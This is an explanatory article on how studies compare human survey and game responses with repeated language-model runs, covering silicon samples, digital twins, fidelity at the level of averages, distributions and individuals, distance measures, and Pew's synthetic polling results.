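# What comparisons of human samples with language model runs show about populations and about individuals

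## The basic comparison: many people, many runs of one model

Since about 2022, researchers have been giving language models questionnaires and experiments that they would otherwise give to people. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program that has learned from a very large body of writing to continue whatever text it receives. The researchers collect answers from both people and the model and compare how similar they are. Some want to learn about the model, others hope to save the cost of recruiting people, and a newer group wants to know whether software can make decisions on someone's behalf.

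In a simple study of this kind, a thousand people each receive 10 dollars and decide how much to pass to a stranger, who has no say in the matter (economists call this the dictator game). These people are the human sample, and each provides one amount. The researchers then describe the same game in writing to one language model and ask it to divide the money, repeating this 1,000 times in a fresh session each time. Each session is a model run, in which the model receives the task once and produces one answer, or one sequence of choices if the task has several rounds. The researchers can then plot the two sets of 1,000 amounts as bar charts and lay one over the other.

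### What happens in a run

A run starts from a prompt, the text that the researchers give the model. The model computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. In an example from *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022), a model might give "home" a high probability and "bananas" a low one after "Can you come", and changing "come" to "eat" reverses this. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the procedure until the answer is complete. This drawing, called sampling, is why the same prompt can lead to 5 dollars in one run and 3 dollars in the next.

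A setting called temperature changes how much a model's answers vary between runs, but not which answer is most probable. The software usually raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose a model puts 60% on giving 5 dollars, 30% on giving 3 and 10% on giving nothing. A temperature of 1 leaves these probabilities unchanged. At 0.5 they become roughly 78, 20 and 2%, and at 2 roughly 47, 33 and 19%. As the temperature approaches zero, the most probable answer comes up every time, so 1,000 runs produce the same answer 1,000 times.

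Nothing carries over from one run to the next unless the researchers paste it into the prompt. So the runs do one job only, which is to trace out a set of probabilities that the model, the prompt and the settings have already fixed. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, make use of this. Where a task has a short list of permitted answers, they read off the model's probability for each one, because that probability equals the share of runs that would end in that answer if the runs went on forever. (When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, no single probability holds the result, and repeated runs are the practical way to get at it.)

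### Prompts and personas

Researchers can also change the prompt from run to run, most often by adding a persona, a description of a person whose answer the model is then to produce. A persona can be anything from a surname to a long record of someone's earlier answers. When such a record comes from a real person, the result is called a digital twin. Three papers that appeared within six months of each other established the practice.

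In August 2022 Aher and colleagues proposed Turing Experiments, which simulate a whole group of participants in a known study. Each persona was a title and a surname, such as "Ms. Olson". They simulated four classic experiments with several of OpenAI's GPT models. One was the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other can refuse, leaving both with nothing. Another was Stanley Milgram's study of obedience, in which participants believe that they are giving electric shocks. The recent models reproduced the known findings in three of the four experiments. The exception was a test of general knowledge, in which most of the participants simulated by some newer models gave the exact melting point of aluminium.

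A month later Argyle and colleagues introduced the silicon sample, a set of model runs, usually with varied personas, that replaces a human sample. They used GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, and built each persona from a real American's survey record, as a short first-person paragraph giving ideology, party, race, sex, income and age. The real backgrounds are meant to correct for who writes on the internet. Those people are not a cross-section of any electorate, so a model without a persona reflects a skewed mixture of them. The share of each vote V in a population is the sum, over all backgrounds B, of P(V given B) times P(B). Argyle and colleagues took P(B) from a nationally representative survey and used the model only for P(V given B). The correction works to the extent that the model's estimate of P(V given B) is accurate. It applies to groups, and they added that it does not imply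 an ability to simulate a specific individual.

In the third paper, *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, the MIT economist Horton (2023) proposed treating the model as a *Homo silicus*, a counterpart to *Homo economicus*, the rational agent of economic theory. Each of his personas was a one-sentence instruction, such as "You only care about fairness between players." All his experiments together cost about 50 dollars to run, and he recommended such experiments mainly as pilots to run before experiments on people.

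### Where the variation comes from

The amounts vary in both columns, but for different reasons. The human amounts differ mainly because the people differ. For example, one person thinks that half is the decent thing to give, while another sees no reason to give anything. People also waver, so part of the spread is noise within each person. If the researchers used no personas, all the runs come from one model and one prompt, so their amounts differ only because of random sampling.

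Matching charts can hide the difference between variation among people and variation among runs of one model. Suppose 400 of 1,000 people gave 5 dollars and the rest gave nothing, and 1,000 runs of one model split the same way. If the 400 givers came back a week later, most would probably give again, because their giving reflects something about them. If the model were run 400 more times, about 160 runs would end in 5 dollars, the same 40% as before, because every run starts from the same model and earlier results don't carry over.

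Personas add a second source of variation. The total variance of the answers is then the average variance within a persona plus the variance between the personas' averages, and the second part arises from the researchers' choice of personas. Horton found that language models lack the natural variety of human preferences "unless they are endowed with differences." In February 2026 Horton, Filippas and Manning published a much enlarged revision of his paper, with 100 runs for each persona and game at a temperature of 1. In one of their dictator games, 52% of the original human subjects had chosen an equal split over an option with a larger total. Without a persona, the models chose quite differently from the human subjects in games of this kind. Each model was consistent with itself, but the models differed from one another. Llama-3-70B leaned towards the larger payoff for the player who decides,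 while GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek leaned towards the larger total.

Even with personas, random sampling may add very little variation. Horton and colleagues also asked GPT-4 whether a shop acts fairly when it raises the price of snow shovels after a storm, using six political personas and four price rises. In about half of the 24 combinations, all 100 runs gave the same answer. A hundred identical answers show that the model gives that answer nearly every time, which a single run could not show, but they have no spread to compare with the spread among people. The models in these experiments date from 2023 and 2024 and newer ones have replaced them, so their particular leanings matter less than the pattern.

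Raising the temperature does not give a model's runs the kind of variety found among people. Teo (2026) tested this with the Qwen 2.5 family of models in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, a working draft by an independent researcher. In one game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to two thirds of the average wins. Human guesses average about 37 and cluster in more than one place. The largest Qwen model settled on 44.44 at every temperature. Across the settings as a whole, a higher temperature widened the single peak in the models' answers but did not create a second one. Pooling differently configured models came closer to the human spread. On Teo's measure of relative spread, a single configuration reached 0.109, the pooled set 0.179 and people 0.200.

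*Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (2025) tested 34 models in 45 configurations on a word-listing task. Many produced a plausible average number of words, but none, alone or combined, showed the full variability of human performance. The paper suggests this is because participants simulated with one model all share the same underlying knowledge.

*Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) distinguishes three views of what repeated runs of a model represent. The model might be one typical person, with the variation across runs resembling one person's changes of mind. It might be the whole population, with each run a random member of it. Or it might be a stock of identities that personas call up. The results above count against the second view, which is the one suggested by a chart of 1,000 runs beside 1,000 people. The third view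 fits the results better, but then the comparison depends on whether the personas actually call up those identities.

### How much a thousand runs can settle

If 400 of 1,000 answers are "5 dollars", the usual formula gives a margin of error of about 3 percentage points either way. If the answers come from people drawn at random from a population, the share of that population who would answer "5 dollars" is probably between 37 and 43%. If they come from runs of one model, the same range estimates the model's probability of answering "5 dollars" to that prompt at that temperature. Ten thousand runs would shrink the margin to about 1 point, but they would not show how a second model would answer, or how the first would answer a reworded prompt.

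This is why Horton could write that with a single model the sample size seems to be one "no matter what." *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) concludes that responses from one model are not independent observations, and that researchers should count the independent units, such as distinct prompts, when they plan a study. Repeated runs are independent draws as evidence about one model under one prompt, but as evidence about anything wider they form a single cluster, much as a thousand blood samples from one patient do. The small spread of model answers makes it more tempting to treat runs as independent observations, because a standard sample-size formula based on that spread will give far too small a sample.

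Some studies account for the difference between sampling many models and running one model many times. In a simulated hiring experiment, Horton and colleagues ran each of 43 models five times per scenario and calculated standard errors with the model as the unit. This let them generalize about models to some extent, which 215 runs of one model would not have allowed. They also translated the snow-shovel question into ten languages, which revealed a difference that more runs in English could not have shown. Personas further to the right were still generally more tolerant of price rises, but "liberal" personas now rated the rises as fairer than "moderate" personas did.

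### Three uses of the same data

Researchers put runs like these to three uses, and the limit just described matters to a different degree in each.

The first is to describe the model's own dispositions. Runs are the right evidence for this because the model is what is being studied, and people serve at most as a point of comparison. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) is an example. An earlier round of the study had 60 "LLM-participants" per model, each completing a series of ratings and choices. Even in such a study, the runs describe the model only under the prompts used. The check on whether the main study was large enough used data from an earlier wording of the prompts, and it assumed without testing that answers would vary in the same way under the corrected wording.

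The second use is to let the model stand in for people in research, which was the aim of Argyle and colleagues and of Horton. No number of runs can guarantee that the results hold for people. *Large Language Models* (2024), which sets out an econometric framework for work with these systems, requires a model used for estimates about people to reproduce human behaviour on the specific survey or experiment being studied. To address this, it proposes collecting answers from at least some real people. How close the match must be depends on the claim, since a model may match people's average answer, the spread of their answers, or each person's answer.

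In the third use, the model acts for someone outside a research setting. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, argue that attention should shift from researchers who replace their subjects with models to ordinary people who let models deliberate for them. They concede that there is little evidence of how often this happens, and that most studies record intentions or self-reported use. Their term "AI delegation" covers anyone who adopts a model's recommendation with little checking. A narrower meaning is more useful for asking whose preferences a decision follows. In this sense, a person delegates by handing a decision to an AI agent, a model set up to take actions, which then decides without asking again. The person it decides for is the principal.

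Suppose each of the 1,000 people with 10 dollars has an agent divide the money for them. A researcher could again draw two bar charts, one of what the people chose for themselves and one of what the agents chose for them. But a person who would have kept all the money cares whether her own agent kept it all for her, not whether the agents were as generous as people are on average.

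## What it can mean for a model to answer like people

Researchers who report that a model behaves like people can mean any of four things. Suppose again that 400 of the 1,000 people with 10 dollars give away 5 and the other 600 give nothing, so the average gift is 2 dollars. A model that gives nothing in every run always produces a plausible answer, since most people did the same, but its average is too low. A model that gives 2 dollars in every run matches the average, although nobody gave 2 dollars. A model that gives 5 dollars in 40% of its runs and nothing in the others matches the whole distribution. The fourth meaning is that the model matches each person's own answer, which a model with the right distribution may not do, because it may give 5 dollars in runs that represent people who gave nothing.

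### Three levels of fidelity

In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) define the claims about averages, distributions and individuals exactly. They split each person's answer to a question, or item, into the item mean, which is the average human answer, and the person's deviation from that mean. In the example, the item mean is 2 dollars, so a person who gave 5 dollars has a deviation of +3 and a person who gave nothing has a deviation of −2.

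Item-mean fidelity requires the model's average answer to each item to equal the human mean for that item. Distributional fidelity requires the model's answers to each item to have the same spread and shape around their average as the human answers. A model that meets both requirements produces the same bar chart for each item as the human sample. Individual fidelity also requires each person's predicted deviation from the item mean to equal their actual deviation. If x is a person's answer, m the item mean and y the model's answer for that person, then y − m must equal x − m for every person and item. Ahn and colleagues point out that shuffling the predictions among people leaves the average and spread unchanged but destroys individual fidelity.

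For a yes-or-no question, the share of people who say yes determines both the average and the spread, so a model that matches the average also matches the spread. When the answers have no order, as in a choice among three political parties, there is no average to match, so researchers compare the share of people and of model runs that give each answer.

A change to a model can improve it at one level and make it worse at the others. Ahn and colleagues scored OpenAI's GPT-4.1 before and after another team fine-tuned it (trained it further) on people's earlier survey answers. The typical spread of its answers to an item rose from 63% of the human spread to 93%. But the correlation between its item means and the human ones fell from 0.77 to 0.59, and it captured less of how individuals differed on particular questions. Few studies include the tests needed to detect this whole pattern. Of the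 52 empirical papers that Ahn and colleagues reviewed, 35 tested only item means, 11 tested distributions, and 6 compared predictions with each participant's own answers across several questions.

Even individual fidelity can be measured in more than one way. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) compared several methods of simulating survey respondents. A fine-tuned model ranked the respondents best, with a correlation of 0.37 between predicted and real scores, but two prompting methods had slightly smaller absolute errors in predicting individual scores.

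### A Turing test for choices

Plausibility falls outside these three levels because it concerns one answer at a time. In 1950, the mathematician Alan Turing proposed that an interrogator talk to a person and a machine and try to tell which is which. Jones and Bergen ran this test with human judges in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), and the judges did no better than chance against three suitably prompted systems. Mei, Xie and colleagues had earlier applied the idea to choices in games in *A Turing Test* (2023; published in PNAS in 2024), using a calculation instead of a judge. Their study is the standard example of a plausibility claim.

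They used six games with eight roles. In the dictator and ultimatum games, the players divide 100 dollars. In the trust game, an investor passes money to a banker, the amount triples, and the banker decides how much to return. In the bomb risk game, a player decides how many of 100 boxes to open and earns money for each, but loses everything if one of them holds the bomb. In the public goods game, four players pay into a common pot, and each receives half of it. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. They earn the most together if both cooperate, but either can earn more by defecting while the other cooperates.

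The human data covered 108,314 people from more than 50 countries. Of these, 88,595 had played the games on MobLab, a platform for classroom experiments, and were mostly college or high school students. The other 19,719 had taken a personality questionnaire. The two main chatbots were versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from March 2023, which Mei and colleagues call ChatGPT-3 and ChatGPT-4. Each played every role in the games at least 30 times in separate sessions. On the personality questionnaire, ChatGPT-4 came close to the median person.

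Mei and colleagues scored each role by drawing one choice at random from the chatbot's runs and one from the human players, 10,000 times. In each pair, the choice that was more common among the human players won, and equally common choices tied. When they paired people with other people as a benchmark, each side won 39.5% of the time on average and about 21% of pairs tied. The table gives each chatbot's wins and losses in percent, and the rest are ties.

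| Role | ChatGPT-4 beside people | ChatGPT-4 won / lost | ChatGPT-3 won / lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator | Always gave $50; people gave about $26 on average | 45.6 / 33.9 | 14.3 / 75.4 |
| Ultimatum, proposer | Always offered $50 | 66.1 / 0 | 34.9 / 45.6 |
| Ultimatum, responder | Most often accepted as little as $1; under a fifth of people would | 38.8 / 42.6 | 23.9 / 63.3 |
| Trust, investor | Usually invested half; people leaned to the extremes | 24.8 / 65.2 | 22.4 / 68.2 |
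| Trust, banker | Returned about $89 of $150; people returned about $59 | 53.0 / 28.4 | 52.5 / 29.5 |
| Public goods | Contributed more than people | 63.4 / 15.9 | 19.7 / 19.8 |
| Bomb risk | Mostly opened 50 boxes; people varied widely | 66.0 / 15.5 | 61.7 / 20.2 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, first round | Cooperated in 92% of runs; 45% of people did | 3.8 / 50.3 | 10.5 / 42.1 |
| Average | | 45.2 / 31.3 | 30.0 / 45.3 |

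On average, ChatGPT-4 passed and ChatGPT-3 failed. Both were more generous and cooperative than people in most roles. Mei and colleagues also estimated how much weight players' choices put on their own payoff rather than their partner's. A weight of 0.5 best fitted both chatbots, and 0.6 best fitted people. Both chatbots' choices, especially ChatGPT-4's, varied less than people's. Mei and colleagues did not count this against the chatbots, because one person who played the same game 30 times might be just as consistent.

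Their conclusion that ChatGPT-4 was statistically indistinguishable from a random human is therefore about single choices, and the model's average can still be far from the human average. In the dictator game, ChatGPT-4 gave away nearly twice as much as people did on average, yet it won more pairings than it lost because an equal split is a common human choice.

### Why the most common answer scores best

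Suppose that people choose A, B and C at 50, 30 and 20%, and that a model says A in every run. The average human probability of the model's answers is 0.50. For a randomly chosen person it is only 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.38, because people sometimes give the rarer answers. In pairings like those Mei and colleagues used, the model wins whenever the person says B or C, which is half the time, and ties otherwise. One random person beats another in only 31% of pairings. The model therefore scores as more typical than a random person on both measures, even though it never says B or C, which half of people choose.

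No model can do better under this rule than one that always gives the most common human answer. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) gives this as the reason some models appear to "beat" humans at being human-like. Mei and colleagues had noted the same property in a footnote, adding that a judge who also knew how the chatbot usually plays would reach the opposite verdict. In the example, such a judge would see an A beside a B and know that the A came from the model.

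A low score can also mislead. In the prisoner's dilemma, ChatGPT-4 won under 4% of its pairings because it nearly always cooperated, while a small majority of people defect. Cooperating is still common, since 45% of people do it. Measured by average human probability, ChatGPT-4 scores 0.46 in this game, only slightly less than a random person's 0.50. The pairing rule gives a very low score to an answer only slightly less common than the alternative, so it measures closeness to the most common answer more than it measures plausibility.

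A simple count of matches with individuals' answers has a similar bias. The model that always answers A matches 50% of the people in the example. A model that produces A, B and C in exactly the right proportions, but assigns them to people at random, matches only 38%. So the model with the worse distribution looks better at predicting individuals, even though it uses no information about them.

### Measuring the distance between two distributions

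To test a claim about the whole distribution, researchers need a number for how far apart two bar charts are. Write p(k) for the share of people who give answer k and q(k) for the share of model runs that do. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV = ½ Σ |p(k) − q(k)|

For the model that always answers A, the distance is ½ × (|0.5 − 1| + |0.3 − 0| + |0.2 − 0|) = 0.50, so half of the model's answers would have to change for the charts to match. The distance is 0 when the charts are identical and 1 when they share no answers.

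Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how much one answer reveals, on average, about whether it came from a person or from the model. The calculation first mixes the two distributions equally, so that m(k) = ½ (p(k) + q(k)), and then averages how far each of them lies from the mixture:

JS = ½ Σ p(k) log₂(p(k)/m(k)) + ½ Σ q(k) log₂(q(k)/m(k))

Answers with a share of zero add nothing to their sum. The result runs from 0 to 1, and in the example it is about 0.31. The mixing step keeps the result finite even when the model never gives an answer that some people give. The older Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ p(k) log₂(p(k)/q(k)), compares people with the model directly and becomes infinite in that case. Saxena and colleagues, who use the Kullback-Leibler divergence for survey questions, avoid this by blending a 1% uniform share into every distribution.

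Both measures ignore the order of the answers. That is right for political parties but wrong for sums of money, where 4 dollars is a nearer miss for 5 than 0 is. Wasserstein distance takes order into account. It is the smallest average distance by which the model's answers would have to move to reproduce the human chart. If F(x) is the share of people who answer x or less, and G(x) the share of runs that do, then

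W = ∫ |F(x) − G(x)| dx

Suppose A, B and C are gifts of 0, 1 and 2 dollars. The model gives 0 every time, so to match people's answers, 30% of its answers would have to move by 1 dollar and 20% by 2 dollars. The average move, 0.70 dollars, is the Wasserstein distance. If C were a gift of 10 dollars, the total variation distance would still be 0.50, but the Wasserstein distance would rise to 2.30 dollars.

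### Why a second human sample is needed

In practice, none of these distances is exactly zero, even between two groups from the same population. If researchers draw two samples of 100 people from a population that chooses A, B and C at 50, 30 and 20%, the total variation distance between the samples will average about 0.08 by chance alone. With 1,000 people in each sample, it will average about 0.02. A model that scores 0.08 against 100 people may therefore be as close to them as a second group of people would be, while a score of 0.50 is far larger than chance would produce.

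The distance expected by chance also grows with the number of possible answers. If people choose among 100 equally popular amounts, two samples of 100 people will be about 0.5 apart on average. That is also the distance between the people in the example and the model that always answers A. A reader who sees only "total variation distance 0.5" therefore cannot tell whether the model is bad or is as close to the people as a second sample of people would be.

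The remedy is to compare the model's distance from a human sample with the distance between two human samples, using the same questions and the same measure. Researchers can split one human sample at random, which shows the effect of chance alone, or recruit a second group, which adds any real differences of time, place or recruitment. The number of model runs should equal the size of the second human sample, because small samples lie further apart. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lists a lower bound beside the Wasserstein distances in its set of behavioural tests. For single-round games the bound is 2.0, so 2 is the best score a model can get there.

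The human pairings in the study by Mei and colleagues provide a reference for plausibility by showing how often one random person's choice beats another's. They don't show how closely a second human sample would reproduce the first one's bar chart, so they are not a reference for distance.

### What later models showed

The chatbots that Mei and colleagues tested are now outdated, but some of the same researchers and others have repeated the games with newer models. For *How Different AI Chatbots Behave?* (2024), Xie, Liu and colleagues collected 50 answers per game from each of five leading chatbots. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B won 46.4% of its pairings against people, the highest rate of the five, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro won 29.9%, the lowest. Yet their Wasserstein distances from the human distribution were almost the same, at 22.3 and 22.2. Llama was much closer to another chatbot, Mistral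 Large 2, at a distance of 4.5. Of all the versions tested, an older GPT-3.5 model was closest to people, probably because its choices varied more.

The generosity also persisted, though it depended on the prompt. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) gave the dictator game to eight models in many wordings. Most models' offers centred on an equal split, whereas an earlier review of human studies found that people give away about 28% on average. Longer system prompts (a developer's standing instructions, placed before the user's request) made several models even more generous. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave away far more when the prompt called the currency "BTC" rather than "Bitcoin".

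In November 2026 Saxena and colleagues reported rerunning five of the six games, with seven roles, on eight language models, including GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. They ran each game 50 times without personas and sorted the answers into ten equal ranges. Several models won more pairings than people did against each other. But every one of them was further from the human distribution than a uniform guess, which puts the same share of answers in each range. The extra distance, calculated from their pairwise comparisons, was about 8 to 18% of the full range of answers. GPT-6 Sol won about 27 percentage points more pairings than the uniform guess, but its distance from people was greater by about 16.5% of the range.

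A uniform guess is hard to beat here because human choices in some of these games are spread fairly evenly. But chance does not explain the gap. If people's choices were spread evenly over the range, 50 draws from a perfect model would differ from the human distribution by only about 4% of the range.

Saxena and colleagues also tested decision models, which assign a probability to each permitted option and write no text. The four leading decision models were closer to the human distribution than the language models in 79 of 80 comparisons, with no clear difference in the other. The ranking reversed on the pairing test, where the language models did better in all 80 comparisons.

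A model that better matches the distribution of human answers can still be worse at predicting individuals. Huang and colleagues tested 20 models on tasks that included games and personality questionnaires. General-purpose models predicted the population average more accurately but understated the diversity of human answers. Models trained on behavioural data preserved more of that diversity but often did worse at predicting individuals. In their experiments, further training on varied behavioural data improved both individual and distributional scores, so the trade-off is not fixed.

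## Matching average opinions and the spread of answers

Pollsters have the most obvious use for silicon samples. They want to know what share of a population holds each opinion and rarely need to know who gave which answer. A silicon sample that reproduced those shares would be useful to them even if it misjudged many individuals.

### A synthetic poll of Americans

The American polling organization Pew Research Center tested this in detail in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, released in September 2026. Its researchers gave a language model the same questions that members of a nationally representative panel had answered in three surveys in January, March and April 2026. The surveys contained nearly 300 questions, most of them political.

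Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) describes how researchers built one synthetic respondent, or digital twin, for each panel member in the study. There were 6,700 twins for the January survey, 3,398 for March and 4,981 for April. Each twin's profile contained the person's demographic details, party, past votes and 71 answers to an earlier survey, on matters such as whether most people can be trusted. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, wrote an "expert reflection" on each profile, a short set of observations about what the details implied. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then answered as the twin, one question at a time, and saw its earlier answers before each new question. Twins received the questions and answer options in the same order as their human counterparts, and in Spanish if the person had taken the survey in Spanish. The researchers weighted the twins' answers as they would weight people's,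 so that the sample matched the adult population.

The researchers scored each question by comparing the shares of twins and people who chose each answer. On abortion, 23% of people wanted it legal in all cases, 37% legal in most, 28% illegal in most and 11% illegal in all. The twins' shares were 13, 49, 37 and 0%. The gaps are 10, 12, 9 and 11 points, an average of 10.5. About 21% of the twins would have to change their answer for their shares to match the human ones.

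The average error across all questions was about 12 points. It was above 15 points on about 28% of questions, and some single answers were off by more than 40 points. Chance explains very little of this, because two random samples of 3,400 people would typically differ by about 1 point on an evenly split question, or somewhat more after weighting.

The errors were larger within most groups than for the public as a whole. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

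| Group | January | March | April | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 11.3 | 14.7 | 11.2 | 12.4 |
| Republicans and those who lean Republican | 15.1 | 16.6 | 16.4 | 16.1 |
| Democrats and those who lean Democratic | 12.2 | 16.7 | 11.9 | 13.6 |
| White adults | 11.7 | 14.1 | 11.6 | 12.5 |
| Hispanic adults | 12.7 | 16.8 | 12.3 | 13.9 |
| Black adults | 14.1 | 18.5 | 12.7 | 15.1 |
| Asian adults | 12.5 | 16.1 | 11.9 | 13.5 |

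A model can match a national average while being wrong about the groups within it, because errors in opposite directions cancel when the groups are combined. If it puts support 10 points too high among Democrats and 10 points too low among an equal number of Republicans, its average for the two groups combined is exactly right.

The next table shows some of the larger misses, in percent of each group.

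| Answer | People | Twins |
|---|---|---|
| Approve of President Trump's performance (April) | 34 | 46 |
| Find it acceptable for immigration officers to cover their faces | 38 | 17 |
| Have heard a lot about data centers | 25 | 3 |
| Know which right the First Amendment protects | 52 | 98 |
| Hispanic adults: at least somewhat likely to follow the World Cup | 43 | 97 |
| Republicans and leaners: favorable view of Israel | 58 | 95 |
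| Democrats and leaners: billionaires are bad for the country | 45 | 86 |

### One answer or a whole distribution

Part of the error probably comes from how the researchers asked the questions. They asked each twin for a single answer, although they note that asking a model to estimate the share of people who would choose each answer is generally more accurate. They did this because they wanted a complete set of answers for every twin, so that they could break the results down by any characteristic and see where the model failed.

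Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, compared two ways of asking language models to predict survey answers. They used 10 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans, and 16 from the World Values Survey, which covered 63 countries in the wave they used. For each question, they gave each of four models the demographic details of about 100 real respondents. One prompt asked for a single answer, predicting "how this specific person would answer". The other asked for the probability that a person with those details would choose each possible answer.

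The probabilities matched the human distribution much more closely than the single answers did. On the American questions, the Jensen-Shannon divergence (0 for a perfect match) was between 0.056 and 0.090 for single answers and between 0.011 and 0.023 for probabilities. On the World Values questions, it fell from between 0.23 and 0.38 to about 0.04 or 0.05 for three of the models. The smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, gave unreadable output for 85% of the World Values prompts that asked for probabilities, and Claude Haiku 4.5 for 40%, so Haiku's good score there is based only on the remaining 60%.

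Collecting a best guess for each person gives a different result from averaging the model's probabilities, because a best guess leaves out the less likely answers. Suppose that 60% of the people with a certain profile favor a law and 40% oppose it, and that the model's probabilities are exactly right. The best guess for each person is "favor", so the guesses for 100 of them give 100% in favor. Averaging the probabilities gives 60%. The silicon samples of Argyle and colleagues are based on averaging the probabilities over all backgrounds.

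Random sampling could in principle restore the missing 40%, but the answers of the models Chen and colleagues tested hardly varied. When they repeated the American single-answer prompts at a temperature of 1, only 1.1% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers and 2.6% of Haiku's changed. By comparison, two runs that drew from a 60/40 split would disagree 48% of the time.

If a language model reports answer probabilities separately for each question, a pollster can see how common each answer is, but not which answers go together in the same person. To learn whether the people who favor one law also favor another, the pollster still needs respondents who each answer both questions.

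### Too little spread

If the best-guess explanation is right, uncommon answers should disappear from a synthetic poll. Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026) reports that this happened. On 47% of the questions, there was at least one answer that no twin chose, while in the human surveys people chose every answer at least once. At least one answer drew less than 1% of the twins on 66% of questions, but less than 1% of people on only 1% of questions.

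The effect is strong when a profile contains little relevant to the question. When asked how often they have trouble falling asleep, 77% of twins answered "some days", compared with 36% of people. No twin reported sleeping four hours or less a night, or ten hours or more, but 7% of people did. A person's politics and income don't determine how well they sleep, so the model had little basis for distinguishing between people and gave nearly everyone a similar answer.

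This doesn't explain why the twins often agreed on an answer that few people give. Among the twins, 92% judged that Iran's influence in the world had stayed the same, compared with 33% of people. When asked how well "keeps his promises" describes Trump, 40% of people chose "not at all well", the most common human answer, but only 3% of twins did. In these cases the model's best guess was wrong for most people, and asking for probabilities would help only if the model gave the right answer a substantial probability.

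The favored answer also depends on the model. In Pew Research Center's *How synthetic polling results change based on the AI model* (2026), GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.6 answered the January survey using identical profiles. Their average errors were similar, at 13.3 and 11.4 points, but GPT-5.1 tended towards the ends of a scale and Opus towards the middle. Among people who had voted for Trump in 2024, 65% approved of him very strongly, compared with 88% in GPT-5.1's results and 46% in Opus's. All of GPT-5.1's twins were dissatisfied with how things were going in the country, compared with 70% of Opus's and 69% of people. But on whether the country's big problems have clear solutions, GPT-5.1 was within a point of the public and Opus was 31 points too low. The two models did best on almost entirely different questions, with no pattern by topic that a pollster could use to choose between them.

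Answers that show uncertainty or ignorance are among those the twins gave less often than people did. Where the surveys offered "not sure", people were about four times as likely as twins to choose it. Nearly all the twins correctly identified NATO's purpose, while only 56% of people did.

### Exaggerated differences between groups

Predicting each person's most likely answer can also turn a small difference between groups into a total one. Suppose that 55% of one group and 45% of another favor a law. If the model predicts that everyone will give the most common answer in their group, the shares become 100% and 0%, and the gap grows from 10 percentage points to 100.

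Chen and colleagues measured this with η² (eta squared), the share of all the variation in answers that lies between groups instead of within them:

η² = variation between groups / total variation

η² is 0 when knowing a person's group doesn't help predict their answer and 1 when it predicts the answer exactly. In the example, with groups of equal size, η² is 0.01 for the people and 1 for the best guesses. The gap in the real results is nearly as large. Americans' political views account for about 1.5% of the variation in their confidence in banks, but up to about 67% of the variation in the models' answers. For attitudes to the roles of men and women, the figures are about 10% for people and 60 to 69% for the models.

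Such errors could mislead anyone who uses a silicon sample to decide which group to address. With single answers from Sonnet 4.6, the typical gap between the most and least favorable groups was 2.3 times the human gap on the American questions and 2.5 times on the World Values questions. Sonnet's answers put the wrong group highest in half of the American comparisons and in 72% of the World Values comparisons. On whether people should provide for themselves or the government should provide for them, education groups differed by under 5 points among people and by 74 points in the model's answers.

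Asking for probabilities did not remove the exaggeration. For Sonnet on the American questions, the median excess of the model's η² over the human one was 0.08 with single answers and 0.10 with probabilities. So the models' probabilities also depend too much on who the person is, and asking for best guesses only partly explains the exaggeration. The larger Claude model exaggerated more than the smaller one. These models had only demographic details to go on, but the twins in the Pew study also had 71 of the person's own answers, and they still made Republicans and Democrats each look far more uniform than they are.

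Some silicon samples understate differences between groups rather than exaggerate them. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) asked GPT-5.4 for probabilities on 16 questions. The average error was 6.6 points for the whole public, but 13.8 among Democrats and 11.7 among Republicans, because the simulated answers in both parties were too close to an even split. The method of building the personas may be partly responsible. The researchers took demographic details from census records and used separate statistical models to predict each persona's party, ideology and past vote, which could give one persona traits that seldom occur together. Pollsters cannot correct every synthetic poll by shrinking the differences between groups, since some polls already understate them.

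### Pilots, familiar topics and the ranking of answers

Silicon samples might still be useful for cheap pilot studies, for topics where models are accurate, or for indicating which answers are more popular.

From the start, Horton recommended using models for pilot studies. Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026) reach the same view in *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, after comparing models with security professionals. The models' answers varied too little and clustered near the middle, so the researchers advise using models to try out surveys and generate hypotheses but not to replace experts. One of their comparisons had only six human experts.

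A synthetic pilot can show that a questionnaire runs properly, but the synthetic answers in the Pew study were wrong about several things a pilot is supposed to find out. Nearly half the questions had an answer that would have seemed unnecessary in a synthetic pilot, including "illegal in all cases" for abortion, which 11% of people chose. The First Amendment question would have looked too easy to be worth asking. Elaborate twins can also be expensive. The January survey had 8,512 human respondents, but the researchers made twins of only 6,700 because of the cost of running Opus 4.6.

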